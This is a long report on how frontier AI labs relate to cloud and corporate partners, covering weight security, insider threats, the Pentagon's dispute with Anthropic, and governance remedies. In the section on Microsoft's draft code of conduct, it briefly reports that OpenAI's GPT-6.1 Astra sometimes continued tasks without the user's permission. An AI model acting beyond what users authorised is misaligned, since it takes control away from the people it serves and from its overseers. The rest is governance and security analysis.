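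The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in 2021. Another flaw let them use the key to open almost any account on Microsoft's email service. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers got the key.

The board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too little priority, and found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. It also noted a separate intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers from another country reached Microsoft's source code and senior staff's email. A large security budget therefore did not guarantee good security, and a lab may get much weaker protection from one hyperscaler than from another.

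Neither breach is known to have exposed model weights, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. But the State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the 2023 breach, using a log that Microsoft sold only to customers who paid for a premium service. A lab that stores its weights in a partner's data centre would similarly be safer if it had its own records of who used them.

Microsoft responded with a large programme of changes. In May 2024 it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals, and in June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had described. It later said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work. Companies can publish measures of effort like these more easily than proof that attackers are failing.

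Outside scrutiny has since weakened. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so they could not return to check Microsoft's progress. That July, Chinese hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into servers that customers ran themselves. The attack did not reach the cloud version, so it is better evidence about the security of Microsoft's software than about the security of the data centres where labs keep their models.

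### More copies in more hands

A lab can watch a few copies of its weights more easily than many. RAND considers it critical, even at SL2, to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Some of its experts wanted to restrict access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

Using several cloud providers is the main way for a lab to reduce any one partner's bargaining power, but it makes the lab's models harder to secure because every cloud that serves a model needs copies of its weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that in 2023 OpenAI shared the weights of its most capable models only with "our technology partner Microsoft". Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud, which should help it bargain but will probably increase the number of copies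 of its weights.

A lab's risk of losing its model weights depends most on its least secure supplier. Suppose that each of three cloud companies has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses them is about 3%. If the lab adds a fourth supplier with a 5% chance, the total rises to about 8%. These figures are invented, but Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing from suppliers with uneven security. Some of its suppliers, such as Volta, are very new.

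Companies that supply no computing can also expose a lab's models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had gained unauthorised access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any model weights. The incident shows how hard it is for a lab to supervise people who work for other companies.

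Investors can be a security risk too. RAND includes "vetting of investors and other positions of influence" among its SL4 measures, implying that influence over a lab is a possible route to its weights. Anthropic would find it awkward to vet Google this way, because Google is its investor, supplier and rival.

Labs can limit these risks for unreleased models, because a model used internally needs far fewer copies than one that serves millions of customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends strengthening protection for the riskiest internal models first. If a safety board holds a model back, the lab can also keep the model's weights out of most partners' data centres, provided that it did not train the model there and no partner has a licence to it.

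### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard promised protection against "corporate espionage teams" and made no exception for teams from its cloud partners. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that the company was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Claude from many ordinary data centres. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the theft of Claude's weights, its staff would have almost unlimited access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

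Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its cloud deployments and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. He later pointed to a change made on 14 May 2025, shortly before the standard took effect, that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covered. The policy defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

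The dispute then shifted to who counts as an "insider". Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have such access. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included people at cloud companies who can reach the machines. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, thought "insider" could naturally include people at partner companies, but did not believe that thousands of them had authorised access to the weights.

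Karnofsky later narrowed the exclusion to people with authorised access. On this reading, Anthropic's promise to stop attackers covers a technician at Amazon who can touch a server but has no permission to use the weights. Karnofsky believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, but said he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. He also could not explain why the policy used broader wording, and said he would push for a clearer version.

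The remaining disagreement is about facts. A defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro system as evidence that being near a server does not give anyone access to its data. Habryka answered that Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing describes protections that most data centres do not yet have, which suggests Anthropic did not think current ones were enough. Neither side could settle the matter publicly without Anthropic publishing details of its defences.

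Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. Karnofsky doubted that their executives would approve one, at least until AI is far more capable. There are strong reasons to agree, since a theft would be a crime against a customer and would endanger a cloud business that depends on trust. Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice reckless and was unsure whether strong security at Anthropic is good for the world. His more modest complaint, that readers could not tell what the policy promised, was fair.

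The ambiguity still matters. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to the chief executive, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic's August 2026 report still placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic shares its unredacted security plans with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, so the trustees can ask who at partner companies has access.

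### Better security, less control

A large cloud company probably gives a lab better protection against criminals and many foreign spies than the lab could have built when it was small. The case is weaker for the most capable states, which neither labs nor cloud companies claim they can stop. It is also weaker when the partner is careless, as Microsoft was in 2023, or when the lab spreads its models over many suppliers of uneven quality.

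The drawback is that the lab no longer decides alone who can reach its weights. It can write rules into a contract and ask for access logs, but the partner controls the building, hires the technicians and often keeps the records. Microsoft can obtain OpenAI's models without misusing its position, since its licence covers the weights. A partner that never copies a model can still learn from working closely with the lab. In its later report on protecting research methods, RAND points out that these are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across documents, code and people's memories.

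Confidential computing could reduce this trade-off by letting a partner run a model without being able to read it. How much it helps will depend on who makes the hardware. If Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, Amazon and Nvidia would probably both have to fail, or cooperate, for the weights to leak. If Anthropic uses Google's chips in Google's data centre, Google designs the hardware meant to stop Google from reading the weights.

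Anthropic plans to lease its own chips in data centres that others build and run. This would give it more say over who can access the machines, but Anthropic would also have to provide more of the security itself, against attackers that no frontier lab can yet keep out.

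## Do corporate partners steady labs and check their founders?

Corporate partners might protect a lab from its own leaders as well as from hackers. OpenAI's outside directors struggled to find out what Sam Altman was doing, and Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. A company with billions of dollars at stake and its own AI engineers could be a better check on founders than a few part-time trustees.

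The argument that corporate partners steady labs and check their founders works fairly well for dangers that would cost the partner money, but poorly for dangers that would mainly harm the public. The best recent test came in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for limiting the military's use of Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all kept working with Anthropic, but only Microsoft publicly defended limits like Anthropic's.

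### Why a large investor keeps watch

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out the standard argument in a 1986 paper, *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*. Monitoring managers costs money, and a small shareholder gets little of the benefit. If a $10 million investigation would stop managers from making a $1 billion mistake, an investor with 0.1% of the shares would save only $1 million and wouldn't pay for it. Amazon, with the 14.6% of Anthropic it held at the listing, would save $146 million.

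A partner is also unusually well informed about the lab. It sees how much computing power the lab uses, runs the lab's models for its own customers, and sometimes has engineers working inside the lab's teams. A pension fund with the same stake would have to rely mostly on what the chief executive told it.

Partners also have reasons to be patient. Amazon's main contract with Anthropic runs until 2036, and Amazon could not sell its large stake quickly without pushing down the price. Amazon would also share the blame if something went wrong. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles, it sued Microsoft too. Banks and hospitals that buy a model through a cloud company will complain to that company if the model causes problems.

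Microsoft's handling of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, shows how a corporate partner can act as a check on a lab. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and within days xAI released a new version, Grok 4. Microsoft already sold an earlier Grok model, but the Verge reported that the company was cautious about adding Grok 4, which did not appear in Azure's public catalogue until the end of September. The delay protected Microsoft's own customers, but xAI had already released the model elsewhere.

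### What research on corporate investors found

Corporate venture capital is money that established companies invest in start-ups. Thomas Chemmanur, Elena Loutskina and Xuan Tian compared it with ordinary venture capital in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (2014). Start-ups with corporate backers produced more patents, even though they were younger, riskier and less profitable. The researchers found signs that the corporate investors understood the technology better and tolerated failure more.

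A lab with a backer like that may feel less pressure to rush out a product. But patents don't measure safety, and tolerance for failure is nearly the opposite of strict supervision. The typical start-up is also tiny compared with its corporate investor, while Anthropic is now a very large company.

In *Swimming with Sharks* (2008), Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt studied when founders accept money from a company that might take their ideas. Founders did so when they needed something only established companies could offer, and when they could protect themselves through secrecy or careful timing. Labs fit the first condition because they needed compute. They fit the second poorly, since the FTC found that partners could learn how labs develop their models. A partner that studies a lab to compete with it is not doing so to benefit the other shareholders.

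Close supervision can also do harm. Mike Burkart, Denis Gromb and Fausto Panunzi argued in 1997 that managers who expect a large shareholder to interfere put less effort into finding new projects. Expecting a partner to interfere might discourage a lab from a reckless launch, but it might equally discourage a safety team from proposing three more months of tests.

### Whose losses a partner counts

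Even a diligent investor mostly cares about losses to its own investment. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost a lab's shareholders $5 billion but remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cost them $100 billion and everyone else $1 trillion.

On average the delay prevents $11 billion of harm, so it is worth its cost to society. But only $1 billion of that harm would have fallen on the shareholders, who lose $4 billion overall. A partner with 14.6% of the shares would lose about $580 million and would oppose the delay, however carefully it had studied the risk. If the chance of an accident were 10%, the shareholders would gain $5 billion from the delay, and the partner would support it.

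These invented figures illustrate why a partner could restrain a founder who takes wild risks with the company but not one who exposes the public to smaller risks. A partner that also earns money from the lab's cloud spending and sales has more to lose from a delay than its shareholding suggests.

Owning parts of several labs weakens a partner's incentive to hurry any one of them. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, owns shares in Anthropic and sells both labs' models. If OpenAI postponed a model and customers switched to Claude on Azure, Microsoft would recover some of its loss. A serious accident at one lab could also bring strict rules for all of them. Microsoft therefore has less reason to hurry OpenAI than OpenAI's other shareholders do, though no published evidence shows it acting on this.

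### Founder control compared with partner consent

If partners were an effective check on founders, labs whose partners hold formal rights should behave more carefully than labs whose founders answer to nobody. The limited evidence does not clearly show this.

| Lab | Who holds control | What a partner could veto | Safety conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Elon Musk | Nothing known | Released Grok 4 without the safety report that rivals usually publish |
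| Anthropic | The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing known | Refused the Pentagon's terms, but withdrew its promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Directors chosen by the nonprofit | Changes to OpenAI's structure | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but added an exception for careless rivals to its safety policy |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 graded companies on their safety practices, giving Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. Among the American companies, the lowest grades went to those firmly controlled by their founders, xAI by Musk and Meta by Mark Zuckerberg. But Anthropic got the highest grade even though none of its partners had a vote or a known veto. The institute campaigns on AI risk and the grades are more than a year old, so they are only a rough guide.

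Anthropic's founders did not yet hold their 50.1% when they received that grade or refused the Pentagon's terms, but they already ran the company without a partner who could overrule them. They used that freedom very differently from Musk. The founders' own aims seem to explain more than the presence of a partner does.

Microsoft's rights at OpenAI also had little to do with the conduct in the table. It used its right to approve the restructuring to win better commercial terms, and its 2023 job offer helped Altman rather than the directors who were trying to check him.

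Investors in general have not lost money by trusting founders. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares, which usually keeps founders in control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't show that control causes success, because founders of promising companies may be better able to demand control. But they suggest that a partner interested in returns has little reason to want tighter limits on Anthropic's founders.

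### Microsoft writes its own safety terms

A partner could also improve safety by setting its own rules. Microsoft's AI division, which Mustafa Suleyman has run since leaving Inflection, says in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that it aims for AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits."

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

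These priorities are stricter than what customers usually ask for, and they address a real problem. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled that month, sometimes carried on with tasks without the user's permission. If Microsoft made the code a condition for every model on Azure, any lab that wanted to sell there would have to meet it, and a partner's control over distribution would raise safety standards.

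Microsoft has not done that. The draft code covers only Microsoft's own models, and the company had not yet used it in training at publication. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Microsoft can also change the code whenever it likes, just as OpenAI and Anthropic can change their safety policies.

Microsoft relies on other rules for the models it sells now. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft also reports in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that it strengthened its pre-release reviews this year.

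Human control mainly guards against models that disobey. It offers much less protection against people who give an obedient model harmful orders, which was the issue between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon with special versions, called Claude Gov, through its partners' platforms. The terms of use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce either limit technically, because it could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

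In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline.

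On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped them from renting computers to Anthropic or selling Claude. The Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $50 million per half-year. Sales through the three clouds were about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 150 times as much. The government could therefore do far more damage to Anthropic through its partners than by withdrawing its own business.

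The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Some customers still left, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft did

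Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth around this time. Citing two people briefed on the meeting, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up. Albergotti also reports that one investor said Anthropic had asked it to keep quiet, so public silence is not good evidence that an investor disagreed with the company.

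By 6 March all three cloud companies had said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers had studied the notice and decided it allowed this, Fortune (2026) reported. A Google spokesperson gave the same interpretation in *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). These statements all came from spokespeople answering reporters, and no company had published one of its own, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

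Amazon then helped carry out the Pentagon's decision. Lamba (2026) reports in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* that on 10 March the company said it was moving customers' military work from Claude to other models on its cloud. Amazon kept those customers whichever model they used.

Microsoft went to court on Anthropic's side the same day. In its brief, Microsoft (2026) asked the judge to pause the designation, mostly because of the cost to contractors. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but gave companies like Microsoft no time. Microsoft also warned that the government might use such designations in other contract disputes.

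Microsoft added that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or let autonomous machines become able to start a war on their own. GeekWire read this as agreement with Anthropic on both points. Microsoft did agree on surveillance, but its wording on weapons is narrower. A drone that chose and killed its own targets in a war already under way would break Anthropic's limit but arguably not Microsoft's.

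Companies were more willing to complain together than alone. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that a trade association whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI wrote on 4 March to express concern. Several associations later filed court briefs for Anthropic. Some of the partners' staff went further than their employers. GeekWire reports that 37 engineers and researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a separate brief.

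Investors who were not also suppliers were divided. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six. One disagreed with Anthropic's position, while another thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq sought a solution with Anthropic and other investors. Reuters reported that these talks focused on avoiding a ban across all Pentagon contractors.

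There is no published account of Amazon, Google or Microsoft asking Anthropic to drop its limits. Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy, but neither has said what Jassy advised.

### The outcome so far

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Lin also blocked the order that would have stopped contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

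The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the military's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

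On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Claude. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). By September it expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic within weeks (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Google, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, was therefore competing for the work Anthropic was losing.

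Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It has kept both limits and, despite the dispute, raised $93.5 billion from the public in November.

### Were the partners a shield or a route for pressure?

The government could threaten Anthropic's computing and sales only because other companies controlled them. A lab with its own data centres would still have lost military contractors as customers, but Hegseth could not have ordered a cloud provider to cut off its computing.

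The partners' lawyers nonetheless made a large difference in the first week of March, before any judge had acted. If Amazon or Google had taken Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic might have lost much of its computing power within days. Both companies interpreted it more narrowly and kept working with Anthropic just after the president had denounced it, which took some nerve because both sell to the government.

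It was also in their interest. The Pentagon's main cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion, shared between Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth tens of billions, and Anthropic was the biggest customer for Amazon's Trainium chips. This mutual dependence should stop partners from wrecking a lab, and here it seems to have worked. It might not hold if the government threatened something the partners value more, such as their export licences or their treatment in antitrust cases.

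The partners protected Anthropic's business more than its limits. Claude stayed on sale to everyone except the military, which moved to models whose makers had accepted its terms. Anthropic's limits held because Amodei and his colleagues were willing to lose the contract, and nothing in the public record suggests Amazon would have made the same choice. Jassy would not defend the limits in a private meeting. If Amazon had held a veto over Anthropic's largest contracts, as Microsoft did over OpenAI's structure, the founders would have found it harder to refuse the military's terms.

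### Which parts of the case survive

There is better evidence that partners steady labs than that they check founders. Partners supplied money before the labs had much revenue, they test models before selling them, and in March 2026 they had strong enough reasons to keep supplying Anthropic through a political attack. This stability helps a safety body, because a lab close to collapse has few choices left.

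The claim that partners check founders is much weaker. Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic, so their influence there depends on contracts and private advice. They would probably use it against a founder whose recklessness threatened their investment. But nobody has yet reported a partner using its influence to make a founder more careful about harm to the public. The nearest example is Microsoft's caution over Grok 4, but Microsoft was deciding what to sell under its own name.

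## Which arrangements would keep a safety body's power real?

Most proposals for protecting a lab's safety body would give it more power, but Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who thinks OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of their mission in 2023, argues that too much power is also dangerous. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) studied companies that take investors' money but let "guardians" whom the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They found only three where the mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

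The usual worry is that guardians do too little. For example, Weiss (2026) notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that technology partners can use their leverage over a lab at the expense of safety. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no reward tied to the mission's success.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to an independent board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The board looked after the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would harm the brand.

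For about twenty years, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The board says, for example, that it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. By 2021 the board objected to sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. That July, over Unilever's objections, it had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids a company to sell in one area and refuse to sell in another, so leaving the territories meant leaving Israel. But the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had added a line to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

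At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. Unilever also published disappointing results around that time, so the boycott probably doesn't explain the whole fall. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

The board sued after that deal closed. Unilever settled, promising $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and, later, $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. The board sued again in 2024, saying Unilever had not kept its promises. After Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, the new parent company imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct, and former directors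 have gone to court over the changes.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. The case supports their warning about guardians who start fights they can't win. But it also shows that the board's written rights did little to restrain Unilever. Unilever owned the business and chose the person who ran it, so it could make the deal first and argue in court afterwards. On this reading, the directors had too little control over the company's assets. Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

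### A trust that investors can end

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's original design, in which a large enough majority of shareholders could end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. They call this a "kill switch". Trustees who know they could lose their position should avoid extreme decisions, so shareholders may never need to use the switch. Fried told Gioino that such guardians can push a company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He added that nobody has tested the arrangement.

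One objection is that a guardian whom investors can remove will fail when its judgment costs them the most. Fried and Reiter reply that investors would probably not remove the trustees if humanity were really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism or government action. That may be true when the danger is plain, but then few people would need a trust to tell them to stop. A harder case is a model with a disputed 1% chance of causing a disaster. Delaying it could benefit society but lose shareholders money, and they could tell themselves that the trustees were being unreasonable. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* similarly objects that Anthropic has not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike.

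Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect society, but they expect few companies to adopt guardians without one. That is a fair practical point, because even a perfectly protected trust is no use if labs refuse to create it.

Anthropic's stock market listing has weakened the case that the switch protects investors, because founders and employees now appear to control the switch. Employees also gained a say over one of the trust's four board seats. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its attempt to remove the director without cause, and put the question to a staff vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, sits on the committee. If the committee and the staff both opposed the trustees, the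 trust could be sure of filling only three of the seven seats.

A lab could also reduce the risk of overreach by giving its safety body narrower powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release but cannot dismiss the chief executive, so it may need less restraint from investors than the 2023 board did.

### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), offers a different explanation for weak safety bodies. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies lose their social commitments. For example, a bidder who plans to make more money by polluting might offer a high price for a company. Each shareholder owns too little to change the result, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Managers who want to keep control therefore choose the dirtier, more profitable strategy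 before any bidder appears.

OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but the chapter argues that this may have been the wrong group to guard against. Both labs gave shares to employees and technology companies they could not do without, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the lab by leaving. Altman told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

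A partner can hurt a lab that depends on it as a supplier, and amoral drift explains why the partner would want the lab to choose profit over caution. A second supplier reduces the dependence but does nothing about the drift if it also buys shares, as Amazon planned to do at OpenAI. The chapter suggests that a supplier paid only in cash would prefer a stable, careful customer. This is probably too hopeful, because cloud companies earn more when a lab trains larger models and serves more users, whether or not they own shares.

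The chapter proposes changing how labs pay people and raise money. Employees could receive more shares if the lab met safety goals and fewer if its models caused accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and harm might appear years after employees receive their shares. The chapter suggests that an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust should do the measuring. Labs could also sell bonds that they don't have to repay if they keep to their mission, or cheap debt that turns into shares if they abandon it. Few investors would buy either on the scale that a frontier lab needs.

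The chapter acknowledges that its account of the 2023 crisis is partly speculation. It came out before the Musk trial and assumed that labs would stay private. Anthropic can now afford to pay more people in cash, but it also has the dispersed shareholders that Hart and Zingales worried about. The founders' votes and the trust's board seats would still block a hostile bidder.

### What each remedy would change

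A remedy can make it easier for a lab to survive without a partner, restrict what the lab and its partners can renegotiate, or move a decision to someone outside the lab.

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reserves | Improve the lab's outside option | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms soon after raising $30 billion |
| Consent rights in partner contracts | Restrict renegotiation | Poor, since OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause |
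| Publishing trust documents | Makes changes harder to hide | Outsiders found weaknesses, but no decision is known to have changed |
| Conditions enforced by a state | Restrict renegotiation and give officials some influence | The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI |
| Evaluators inside labs | Move information outside the lab, but not decisions | METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on risk |
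| Public compute | Would improve the lab's outside option | None at the scale of a frontier lab |
| Binding laws | Move some decisions outside the lab | Little evidence yet on releases |

Anthropic's existing cash and the proceeds of its November share sales total about three and a half times its contractual commitments for the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the company's cash flow was also positive in the first half of the year, so it could probably survive a long delay without new money from its partners.

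In February, two weeks after announcing the $30 billion funding round, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. This fits the idea that money makes refusal easier, though Anthropic's leaders might have refused anyway. But cash cannot quickly replace scarce chips, and it belongs to the company rather than the safety body, so executives could still tell the trustees that the company couldn't afford a delay. One answer would be a reserve that only the safety body could release, to cover cloud bills and staff bonuses during a pause.

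**Consent rights in partner contracts.** A contract could bar partners from releasing a model the lab's safety body has stopped, or provide that safety delays do not count against the revenue targets attached to a partner's funding. The safety body would have to approve any change to these terms. Such clauses would help most where a partner holds a licence, as Microsoft does.

The main weakness of this remedy is that the parties to a contract can agree to drop the protection, as OpenAI and Microsoft could with the AGI clause. A stronger version would make the OpenAI Foundation a party to the contract, so that any amendment would need its signature.

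The Ben & Jerry's directors had stronger protection in writing. The merger agreement let the company seek a court order to stop Unilever from breaching it, but Unilever completed the Israeli deal before the directors sued. A safety body would therefore need advance notice as well as a right to object, because a court cannot easily recover a model once a partner has released it. Partners are most likely to accept such terms when they need the lab's signature, as Google needed the signatures of DeepMind's founders.

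**Publishing trust documents.** Outsiders could not begin to judge Anthropic's trust until the company's certificate of incorporation became public, and the certificate left gaps. In October 2026 loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict how the trust chooses directors. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus later that month.

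Publication gives trustees no new power, but it makes it harder for a lab to weaken them unnoticed. It still leaves some important questions unanswered. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Partner contracts would also need to be public, at least where they affect releases, since a trust with excellent rules can still face a contract that makes delay very expensive.

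Conditions enforced by a state have the best record so far, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She was less sure how it would work in practice, because companies disclose so little and many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

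The settlement left partners some influence over the board. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors in a twelve-month period. Microsoft's 27% of the company in October 2025 was about 36% of those shares. If all of those shares counted toward the two-thirds, removing directors would have required Microsoft's support, though Microsoft could not have removed them alone. New investors have probably reduced its portion since then, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

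State conditions can also change. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because investors disliked its structure. A partner seeking such a change would have a harder task, since it would have to persuade public officials as well as executives, though it could still succeed.

**Evaluators inside labs.** In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can publish independently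 within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

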